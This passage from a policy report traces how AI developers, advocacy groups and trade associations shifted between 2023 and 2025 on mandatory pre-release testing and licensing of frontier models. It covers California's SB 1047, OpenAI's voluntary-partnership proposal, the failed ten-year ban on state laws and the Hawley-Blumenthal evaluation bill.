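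Encode Justice, a youth organisation that later shortened its name to Encode, asked for less at the national level. Its platform, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), called for required evaluations of the most advanced systems and liability for negligent developers, but did not mention a licence. That is closest to mandatory self-testing, though the platform also proposed a global authority to set safety standards. It also asked for audits of discriminatory systems, which may be why its signatories included Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots".

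When Americans for Responsible Innovation launched in March 2024, it proposed adapting rules from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024). Those rules range from mandatory licences for nuclear plants to the standards and reporting that make up much cybersecurity regulation, so the group's initial position is harder to classify. By May 2026, its position was much firmer. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), it described pre-release gates as "necessary but insufficient" and asked for an office with power to fine companies.

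The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the lightest federal programme. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* lists export controls, a registry of advanced chips, whistleblower protection, and a duty on providers of advanced models to know their customers, but not compulsory testing or licensing. In California, however, the fund co-sponsored SB 1047, which went considerably further.

### The testing duty in SB 1047

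SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Before training, the developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check its compliance every year.

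SB 1047 did not require developers to get anyone's approval, so Chilson's claim that a hostile regulator could block a research proposal under the bill fits the Center for AI Policy's permits much better. Even an early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, let developers decide whether their models qualified for an exemption from most of the duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that a developer could claim the exemption by reasonably ruling out hazardous capabilities. The bill combined self-testing and an independent audit with a legal duty, enforced by the state in court, to hold back a dangerous model.

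Wiener weakened the bill in August, largely in response to Anthropic.

| | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | A smaller Board of Frontier Models |
| What the developer owes | "Reasonable assurance" that the model will not cause critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
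| When the attorney general can sue | After a violation, even if nobody has been harmed | Mostly after harm or an imminent threat |

The last change mattered most for testing. A developer that tested carelessly would usually have faced a penalty only if something went wrong or was about to, so the bill would have relied on the threat of a lawsuit, rather than on inspections, to make developers test carefully.

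### Who supported SB 1047 and who opposed it

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, sponsored the bill alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, some against their employers' position. Civil-rights coalitions and security think tanks were much less prominent on either side.

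OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and asked for "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that he too would prefer Congress to act but doubted that it would. He said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, and that leaving the state would not help a company because the bill covered anyone doing business there. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

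In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, writing that a field so young needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement". It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and to face liability if a bad plan led to a catastrophe. This was a retreat from Amodei's testimony a year earlier that legislation should forbid the release of models that failed their tests. Wiener accepted many, but not all, of the changes Anthropic requested. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not formally endorse the bill.

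Google opposed the bill, consistent with its preference in 2023 for existing regulators. Meta objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and so discourage open release. Mozilla shared the concern about open models, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet also lobbied against the bill. a16z complained of arbitrary and shifting thresholds that would burden startups. But the final bill fixed the $100 million floor in the statute, so very few startups would have had any duties.

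Elon Musk wrote on 26 August that California "should probably pass" the bill. He called this a tough call and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. Some people suspected that he wanted to slow OpenAI, a rival he was suing at the time. But his support was in line with his earlier statements, and his own company, xAI, was training models large enough to fall under the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he agreed that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Sunny Gandhi of Encode called the veto evidence of "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street".

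### "Federal rules instead"

There are good reasons to prefer federal rules for this kind of risk. Federal agencies have the classified knowledge needed to test for biological weapons, and a model released in California is available nationwide the same day. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, also asked Newsom for a veto, partly because they thought national-security risks were a federal matter. Newsom was less convinced, writing in his veto message that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

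For some opponents, the level of government was not the main issue. Meta's objection to being held responsible for other people's misuse, and most of a16z's objections, would have applied equally to a federal SB 1047. OpenAI had asked in 2023 for a federal rule stricter than SB 1047. If it objected only to state law, it could have backed a similar duty in Congress, where Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already outlined a federal licence. The main federal safety bill it endorsed that summer, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would instead have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. The Future of Life Institute (2024) warned that this bill and its House counterpart relied on voluntary cooperation, which would probably limit what the safety institute could achieve. In practice, OpenAI's preference for "federal rules" therefore meant replacing a binding state duty with voluntary cooperation.

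OpenAI's 2023 proposal may still have been sincere. The company may have expected Congress to build on a voluntary institute later, or changed its mind about how soon strict rules were necessary. But it did not have to defeat SB 1047 to get federal regulation, because Congress could still have passed a stronger law or overridden California's. After the veto, ECIPE (2024), a think tank in Brussels, thought the debate would inevitably move to Washington. In December a group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill on extreme AI risks, but the session ended within weeks, too soon to show who would support or oppose it.

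OpenAI later became more willing to work with states. In 2026 its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that similar laws in several large states could create "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". By then OpenAI had endorsed an Illinois bill with mandatory outside audits, which it had opposed in California as part of SB 1047. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said OpenAI had worked to weaken both SB 1047 and its successor, was pleasantly surprised.

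Newsom signed that successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It dropped the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviewed state bills up to June 2026, found a similar pattern elsewhere, with the strictest bills failing and more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did becoming law.

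## 2025: frontier developers turn against binding federal rules

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for voluntary federal testing and, in return, protection from state laws. On 8 May Sam Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Microsoft, which like OpenAI had asked for licences in 2023, also opposed pre-approval at the hearing. Google and Meta had never asked for licences, so the main change in their positions was a request that federal law override state laws. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to require tests, but asked for less than it had two years earlier.

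### OpenAI's voluntary partnership

The White House science office had invited comments on a national AI plan. In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department run a partnership with developers, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials could test models at secure government sites, compare American models with foreign ones and check the foreign ones for back doors. Participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state legislation on the safety of frontier models. Lehane cited SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as an example of such legislation.

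Lehane told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal, that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI was offering the government little that it did not already have. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most of the leading developers had promised voluntary testing under President Biden. The new element was that a company could have escaped a binding state law by joining a programme with no power to compel it. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law, so OpenAI did need a federal statute, but one that would restrict the states rather than developers.

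### What Altman rejected in May

Altman's prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), was mostly about data centres, energy and American leadership. He said that advanced AI would not reach its potential "unless it's safe" and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. He did not ask for licensing or compulsory tests.

The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, then asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as rejecting proposals that developers vet their own systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval. Altman did not say whether he thought developers should have to test their own models.

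Cruz's question was also loaded. His warning example, SB 1047, had not required approval at all, and a witness could oppose a heavy-handed process and still want a well-run licence. Altman did not make that distinction. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He was the only one of the four witnesses who did not answer yes when asked whether NIST needed to set standards. He thought industry should work out the standards first and a government body could adopt them later.

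In his 2023 testimony, Altman had started from the opposite worry. O'Brien (2023) reported the first quotation below in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*.

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | "will be critical to mitigate the risks" | "some policy is good", but it is "easy for it to go too far" |
| Approval before release | A new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | "disastrous" |
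| Federal testing | A model must pass dangerous-capability tests before deployment | "purely voluntary and optional" |
| Outside testers | Let a nonprofit test GPT-4; wanted independent audits | "a critical part" of OpenAI's process |

OpenAI had stopped calling for licensing and for a requirement that models pass tests, but it still supported testing. Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that outsiders had found many problems that OpenAI's own staff might have missed, but Hickenlooper had asked only about evaluations "done voluntarily".

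In August OpenAI applied the same idea to California, where legislators were considering SB 53. OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both. The European code spells out how to meet duties in a binding law, whereas a CAISI agreement was voluntary, so the proposal would have let a developer choose the lighter option.

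### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft's retreat from its 2023 licensing plan was nearly as large as OpenAI's. At the May 2025 hearing its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman and said that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states. He was more open to other federal rules. He told the committee that a country that does nothing cannot influence standards abroad, and that it would help the industry if the federal government led on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He did not say whether those reviews should be compulsory. His position therefore rules out only licensing, and is about equally consistent with voluntary testing and with mandatory testing that gives the government no power to block a release.

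Google had less earlier support for binding rules to retract. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google again preferred rules for particular applications, but it now also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and "a unified national framework" focused on national security. Its tone had also hardened, and it complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Google did not say whether its national framework would require testing. According to Meyer, however, it wanted an international norm that only a company's home government would evaluate that company's models in depth, which suggests that Google expected the US government to do some in-depth evaluation.

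Meta's 2025 submission asked for "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda", as quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. On its face, this would leave in place state laws that fit the administration's agenda, so Meta was asking more for protection from particular policies than for uniform rules across states.

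### Anthropic's smaller retreat

Anthropic sent its submission to the same office a week before OpenAI did. Anthropic (2025) wrote that if there was evidence of critical national-security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". The government first had to be able to gather and judge that evidence, so Anthropic asked it to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST write national-security tests with the intelligence agencies, and give the testers classified computing facilities.

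Anthropic already had some evidence from testing its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It had checked this finding in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. It had also tested R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released openly in January. Anthropic judged that R1 did not have dangerous abilities, but found that it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026. If that forecast was right, a government that waited for conclusive evidence before starting to build a testing agency would probably be too late.

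This was still a weaker request than Amodei's in 2023, when he told senators that legislation could forbid the release of models that failed their tests. The 2025 submission made the duty to test conditional on evidence and did not mention a consequence for failing.

In July Anthropic proposed a still lighter duty, a transparency law for the largest developers. They would have to publish their safety plans and summaries of their test results, and a company that lied about following its plan would break the law. No official would license a model or decide whether it had passed. Later that month, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the administration's plans for safety testing and called transparency standards one of the "crucial next steps". By the summer of 2025, no leading developer was publicly asking Congress for the kind of approval that three of them had supported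 in some form in 2023. Anthropic differed from the others in wanting at least some binding requirements and in opposing the year's main attempt to remove state requirements.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. When Congress had overridden state laws in other industries, it had usually replaced them with a national rule, but this bill contained none. It went further than OpenAI's March proposal because it would have freed companies from state rules even if they shared no models with the government. Representative Jay Obernolte, a leading supporter of the ban, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete.

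OpenAI supported a single federal approach more clearly than it supported the provision itself. When Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period", Altman said he was not sure what that meant but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". In June he said on a podcast that a patchwork of state rules would be "a real mess", and Lehane posted in favour of preemption.

Google, Meta and Microsoft worked at least partly through others. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* cites a June Financial Times report that the head of the trade association INCOMPAS was lobbying for the ban on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta told reporters it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertising for the ban. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft, because it had not mentioned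 preemption in its March submission and an association can lobby for something that not every member asked for. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea had come from a16z, and that the big companies "all wanted it" but thought it too greedy to request directly. This is a single anonymous account, and it does not hold for Anthropic.

Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article in June. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called a moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", which would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". His company was a member of TechNet, a trade association that had suggested a moratorium on state frontier-AI laws until national standards existed. Membership of an association therefore does not reliably show a developer's own position.

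Senators first tied the ban on state AI regulation to $500 million of federal broadband money, then offered to cut it from ten years to five, with exceptions for child safety. Neither change won over the Republican opponents. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, and the one vote to keep it may have been a mistake made after four in the morning, according to Perrigo and Chow (2025) in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*. The ban would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard, so the vote did not measure support for preemption with one.

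### Why the companies changed

The most obvious explanation for the shift is the new administration. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in January, and OpenAI's submission opened with a quotation from the order Trump issued to replace it. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, Lehane said that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". Congress had changed as well. Cruz called "standards" a code word for regulation, and Schatz, a Democrat, said he knew of nobody on his side proposing European-style pre-approval. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

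The election is unlikely to be the full explanation, because OpenAI had already settled on most of its 2025 policy by then. In the summer of 2024, when Biden was still president, it had fought SB 1047 and backed voluntary federal testing. The election better explains why Altman was willing to call prior approval disastrous in public. Anthropic faced the same administration and still raised the possibility of compulsory tests, so the politics did not lead every developer to the same position.

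OpenAI gave competition with China as a reason. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and that state laws would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. But two months later, when Cruz asked Altman how important DeepSeek was, he answered, "Not a huge deal." Anthropic had looked at the same model and concluded that the government needed to do more testing.

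How far a review would set the United States back in the race depends on how long it takes. Senator Cynthia Lummis put the American lead at about six months. A review that took 60 days, the deadline in the Center for AI Policy's model bill, would use up a third of that lead if the developer stopped work while it waited. But the developer could train its next model in the meantime, so the review would delay sales much more than research. Delayed sales would still matter if, as Smith and Altman argued, the winner will be the country whose products the rest of the world adopts. That is a reason to make decisions quickly, but it is a weak objection to a test that does not delay the release.

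Altman also cited OpenAI's experience in the EU, where he described a long process before a model could be released. The company had a running joke about launching features that were "not available in the EU". He found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules. Seeing a proposal turned into legal text is a good reason to reconsider it, and the disputes over SB 1047 had shown how much the details matter.

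But this experience was mostly with other kinds of law. Lummis blamed Europe's data-protection rules for the delays, and the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025, three months after Altman spoke. California never enforced SB 1047. OpenAI was willing to sign the European code and to recommend it to Newsom as a substitute for state rules, which suggests that it could accept detailed safety duties. On the June podcast, Altman said that years of rulemaking could not keep up with the technology and that he would prefer something adaptive and aimed at risky capabilities. His 2023 proposal was also aimed at risky capabilities, so his objection supports a faster regulator more than it supports voluntary rules.

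Commercial interest is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's change of position, but it is hard to test. In May 2023 ChatGPT was, in Altman's words, "a curiosity". Two years later more than 500 million people used it every week, and OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data-centre project with its partners, so a delayed release would cost it much more. But critics had also attributed OpenAI's support for licences in 2023 to commercial interest, so a useful explanation must show why the same motive led to opposite positions. OpenAI may have supported licences while it was far ahead because they would mainly have held back its rivals, then opposed them once its rivals had caught up. Internal documents comparing what a licence would cost OpenAI and its competitors could support this explanation, while a decision by OpenAI to back a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would count against it.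 Anthropic's policy is not a clear counterexample, because Anthropic already ran the tests it wanted others to run.

The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's leaders sincerely came to think the risk was smaller. Lehane told Axios that companies like his had "gotten pretty comfortable" with how they released models, and that the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity. By then OpenAI had more than two years of experience with a very widely used product, which gave it evidence about models like those it had already sold.

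It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models for which OpenAI's founders had wanted licences. In his 2025 testimony, Altman predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive during Trump's term and would "create new risk areas", so he expected the dangerous models sooner and still wanted less oversight of them. These positions are consistent only if he had gained confidence in OpenAI's own precautions or lost confidence in the government's, and his remarks about learning how the world works suggest the latter.

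OpenAI supported mandatory testing again in 2026, but this does not show which explanation is right, because both the politics and the models had changed by then. That September, Altman praised the administration's voluntary review of a new model as a "productive process", and the model was the first that OpenAI had rated "critical" for its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

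## 2024–2025: trade associations back voluntary testing and oppose mandatory review

Three weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, supporters and opponents of the California bill signed a joint letter asking congressional leaders to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, organised the letter, and more than 60 other organisations signed it (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the trade association TechNet, all of which had opposed the bill, and Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored it.

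They could agree on the letter because it left out the question that had divided them, whether developers should have to submit their models for testing. The signatories asked Congress for legal authority and money for an institute that would do research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation", and the two bills they supported relied on voluntary cooperation. Safety groups could see the institute as a first step toward a testing law, and trade associations as a substitute for one. Even the Center for AI Policy signed, six months after publishing its licensing bill. Neither bill became law before the session ended.

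### What industry wanted from a federal tester

In April 2024 BSA, a trade association for business-software companies, helped lead a letter in which more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's work on AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). In July, supporters of a permanent AI Safety Institute gave a commercial reason for it in another letter, quoting the institute's slogan that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation". That letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

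A company that sells software to hospitals and banks has cautious buyers, who find a public body's tests more convincing than the company's own. The signatories of both letters also worried that other countries would write the standards if the United States had no institute, which could force American companies to pass foreign tests. These are good reasons for the government to develop tests, but they do not require the tests to be mandatory.

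The associations defended NIST again when the new administration was considering cuts. In March 2025, TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and five other groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), praised a "light-touch, non-regulatory approach" and warned that downsizing NIST would damage the industry.

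Trade associations' support for voluntary testing is mostly consistent with their opposition to mandatory review, because a non-regulatory federal laboratory cannot stop a company from selling its product. Companies can still use the laboratory's expertise and cite its results to customers. The laboratory may also learn more than a regulator would, because a developer can show it an embarrassing result without risking a launch. But the developer can also withhold that result, and the models the government most needs to see may be the ones developers prefer to keep private.

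TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, suggested in its March submission to the White House that companies joining voluntary safety testing receive tax credits, deductions or grants. It also wanted federal buyers to favour companies that showed a commitment to responsible AI, including those that already had testing agreements with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two developers with such agreements at the time, so this preference would have helped them compete with the startups that TechNet asked officials to protect.

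Rewards would probably attract developers that expected their models to do well. A company is unlikely to submit a model for a tax credit if a bad result could delay a launch worth far more.

### Business software and consumer platforms

Much of the difference between the associations comes from what their members sell. BSA's members sell to other businesses, and BSA asked for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard" that would make companies in every industry confident enough to adopt AI (Mitchell, 2025, *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement*). In the same submission, BSA asked for a dedicated technical initiative to advance AI science, and in May it asked the government to keep a group of staff working on it. The administration was about to remove "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, so BSA may have been defending the institute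 in terms officials would accept.

ITI wanted clear, risk-based rules that would not unnecessarily restrict AI in cybersecurity and business software, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*.

NetChoice (2026) describes itself as an association of online businesses that promotes free enterprise and free expression. It focused on opposing state bills and asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act, a frontier-model safety bill, according to NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence*. Consumer platforms have less to gain from an official tester than companies that sell software to hospitals, because a hospital may ask its supplier for test results and chatbot users rarely do.

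This explanation has limits, because large companies belong to several associations. Google and Meta signed the October letter themselves. CCIA did not sign it, although its *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) cites both companies' inventions as its members' work. CCIA signed the letter to Lutnick five months later.

| Association | Mainly represents | October 2024 letter to Congress | March 2025 letter to Lutnick |
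|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Large technology companies | Organised it | Did not sign |
| BSA | Business-software companies | Signed | Did not sign |
| TechNet | Technology executives, from startups to the largest companies | Signed | Signed |
| CCIA | Computer, communications and internet companies | Did not sign | Signed |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Businesses in every industry | Did not sign | Did not sign |
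| NetChoice | Online businesses | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, from a centre-left position | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Groups that did not sign the letters did not necessarily oppose testing. The US Chamber of Commerce signed neither, yet in September 2025 it gave NIST detailed advice on a proposed standard for testing AI. Writing for the Chamber in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) asked NIST to put adversarial testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, at the centre of the standard instead of in an optional appendix. He also wanted companies to keep monitoring their systems after release and to rate the severity of their findings on a common scale, though he expected the standard to be voluntary.

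The following month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a narrow exemption from criminal law for researchers who test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material. Laws against such material may prevent this testing.

### The arguments against a duty to test

When the associations wrote to the White House in March 2025, no bill before Congress would have required federal testing, so few of them argued against mandatory testing directly. Their opposition shows mostly in what they asked for instead and what they said about state bills.

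NetChoice (2026) made the argument about measurement most forcefully, in testimony against an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of frontier developers. It said there were "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies" for such audits, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million if they failed to comply by January 2028. It also complained that nobody could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". TechNet made the point more mildly in 2025, asking for more research on how to measure dangerous capabilities.

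This is a strong argument against requiring models to pass a test, because an agency with a poor test could block a harmless model and approve a dangerous one. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to let officials test their models. Officials improve their methods by using them on real models, and a voluntary scheme limits them to the models that companies offer. Certified auditors are also unlikely to appear before anyone has to hire them, and an Illinois bill that mandated outside audits allowed about 19 months for this. OpenAI endorsed that bill in 2026, so at least one large developer thought it could comply with such a requirement.

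TechNet was less absolute than NetChoice. In addition to the research, it suggested "narrowly tailored requirements" that would set standards for models that raised national-security concerns. It did not say whether these requirements would include compulsory tests, but the wording would allow them.

The Chamber's October letter contains some of the best evidence that official review would delay releases, though the Chamber was complaining about government purchasing. It wrote that companies wait 8 to 12 months for approval to sell cloud products and AI models for sensitive Defense Department work, and that adding an AI feature to a product civilian agencies already use often means certifying the whole product again. A challenger that spends $500 million a year would spend between $333 million and $500 million during a wait that long before making its first sale.

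Those procedures check whether a system can safely hold government data, which is a larger task than testing a model for a few dangerous abilities. The seller can also keep supplying other customers while it waits. The figures show how slow a federal review can become, but not how long a capability test would take. CAISI has tested unreleased models under its voluntary agreements, but developers have little reason to worry about slow testing when they are free to release on schedule. A compulsory test could delay a release, so it would need a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

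TechNet also warned that China and other adversaries would try to steal model weights. It gave this as a reason for the government to help protect laboratories, but it could easily become an objection to testing. If a law made developers send copies of their weights to an agency, thieves could steal them from the agency as well as from the developers. The copies would also contain some of the companies' most valuable trade secrets.

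Most tests do not require officials to have a copy of the model. They can send it questions while it runs on the developer's computers, with its safeguards switched off if necessary. They might need the weights to test how easily a thief could retrain the model, but they could do that at the developer's premises. Concern about leaks is therefore a weak reason to prevent testing altogether, though it is a good reason to limit what officials can take away.

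### Existing regulators and one national rule

The associations also argued that existing law already covered most of what AI could do. CCIA wanted legislation only for risks "unique to AI systems" that did not arise with people or ordinary software, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*. In March, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had recommended listing existing laws and filling only the gaps.

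This is close to what IBM and Google argued in 2023, and it leaves the same gap, because no sector regulator examines a general-purpose model before release. CCIA's own criterion might justify a new law to fill that gap, since no ordinary program can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen.

Existing law is a stronger reason not to require tests in hiring and lending, but the Chamber undercut that argument by also asking to weaken the rules that regulators enforce there. In its October letter, it asked that people alleging discrimination by an AI model generally have to prove intent, and that lenders using complex models get a "safe harbor" from the duty to explain why they refused credit. The Chamber argued that statistical gaps can arise innocently and that a rule based on them discourages useful models. Under its proposal, an employer whose hiring model had a selection ratio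 of 0.6, like the stricter model in the earlier example, would generally be liable only if someone could prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

The associations agreed most closely on replacing state laws with one national rule, but they wanted different versions of it. CCIA asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models completely, leaving states to fill particular gaps. TechNet proposed a temporary moratorium on state frontier-model laws. It also proposed a voluntary partnership, much like OpenAI's, in which companies and the government would share information about security threats in exchange for federal preemption. The Chamber wanted a single standard for AI generally.

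The Chamber counted more than 1,100 state AI bills in 2025 to show how bad the patchwork of state laws had become, and CCIA said that about 200 had passed. Most had little to do with testing frontier models, and even in 2026 only a handful of states had frontier-model laws. The Chamber's main example was Colorado's SB 205, which regulates decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care. The Chamber cited a projection that SB 205 could eliminate up to 40,000 jobs. Even if correct, that projection is not evidence of what it would cost to test a few of the largest models for dangerous abilities.

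The argument for uniformity also supports strict and lenient national rules equally, since a national requirement to test every frontier model would end the patchwork of state laws as effectively as a national voluntary scheme. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that federal regulation is most likely when supporters of regulation can compromise with companies that fear a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. If so, the associations' campaign against state laws could have helped bring about the federal mandate they opposed.

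### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first bill of the new Congress to make federal testing a condition of release. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would require the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could sell such a model or publish its weights without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

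As written, the bill provides for government testing but no power to block a release. It has no approval step or pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in testing. This is a lighter duty than the licences the same two senators had proposed in 2023. Some reports overstated the bill's powers, as in Nextgov's headline *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

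In practice, officials might still have been able to delay a release. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not define what it means to "participate" in the programme, so the department could keep a developer waiting by asking for more material. The bill also has no rules for protecting the weights and trade secrets the department would collect, although other federal laws restrict what officials can disclose. Setting a deadline and requiring testers to work on the developer's own computers would have addressed much of the industry's likely criticism without weakening the tests.

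The fine might also have been too small. A developer that spends $5 billion a year spends about $13.7 million a day, so the minimum daily fine would increase its spending by roughly 7%. A company racing a competitor might pay that for a few weeks, unless a court imposed more than the minimum. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, however, described the fine as large enough to hurt even the biggest companies.

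The measurement problem was more serious for this bill than for a narrow test of hacking skills. The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include weaponisation and loss of control but also significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A laboratory test can show whether a model will break into a replica network, but it can tell us little about the model's effect on the labour market, which depends on how many employers use the model and what they do with it.

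Even imperfect tests would have been useful to the senators, who wanted evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

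### Who opposed the bill and who supported it

Hawley and Blumenthal said companies were putting untested products on the market. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI". The announcement listed no organisations that endorsed their AI evaluation bill.

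The clearest public opposition came from free-market commentators. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argued that the bill would divert companies' time and money from keeping America ahead in AI to "bubble-wrapping" their products. It also found the mention of nationalisation ominous. It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill gives officials no explicit veto, but Ball's warning is fair because they could use their open-ended right to demand information as one.

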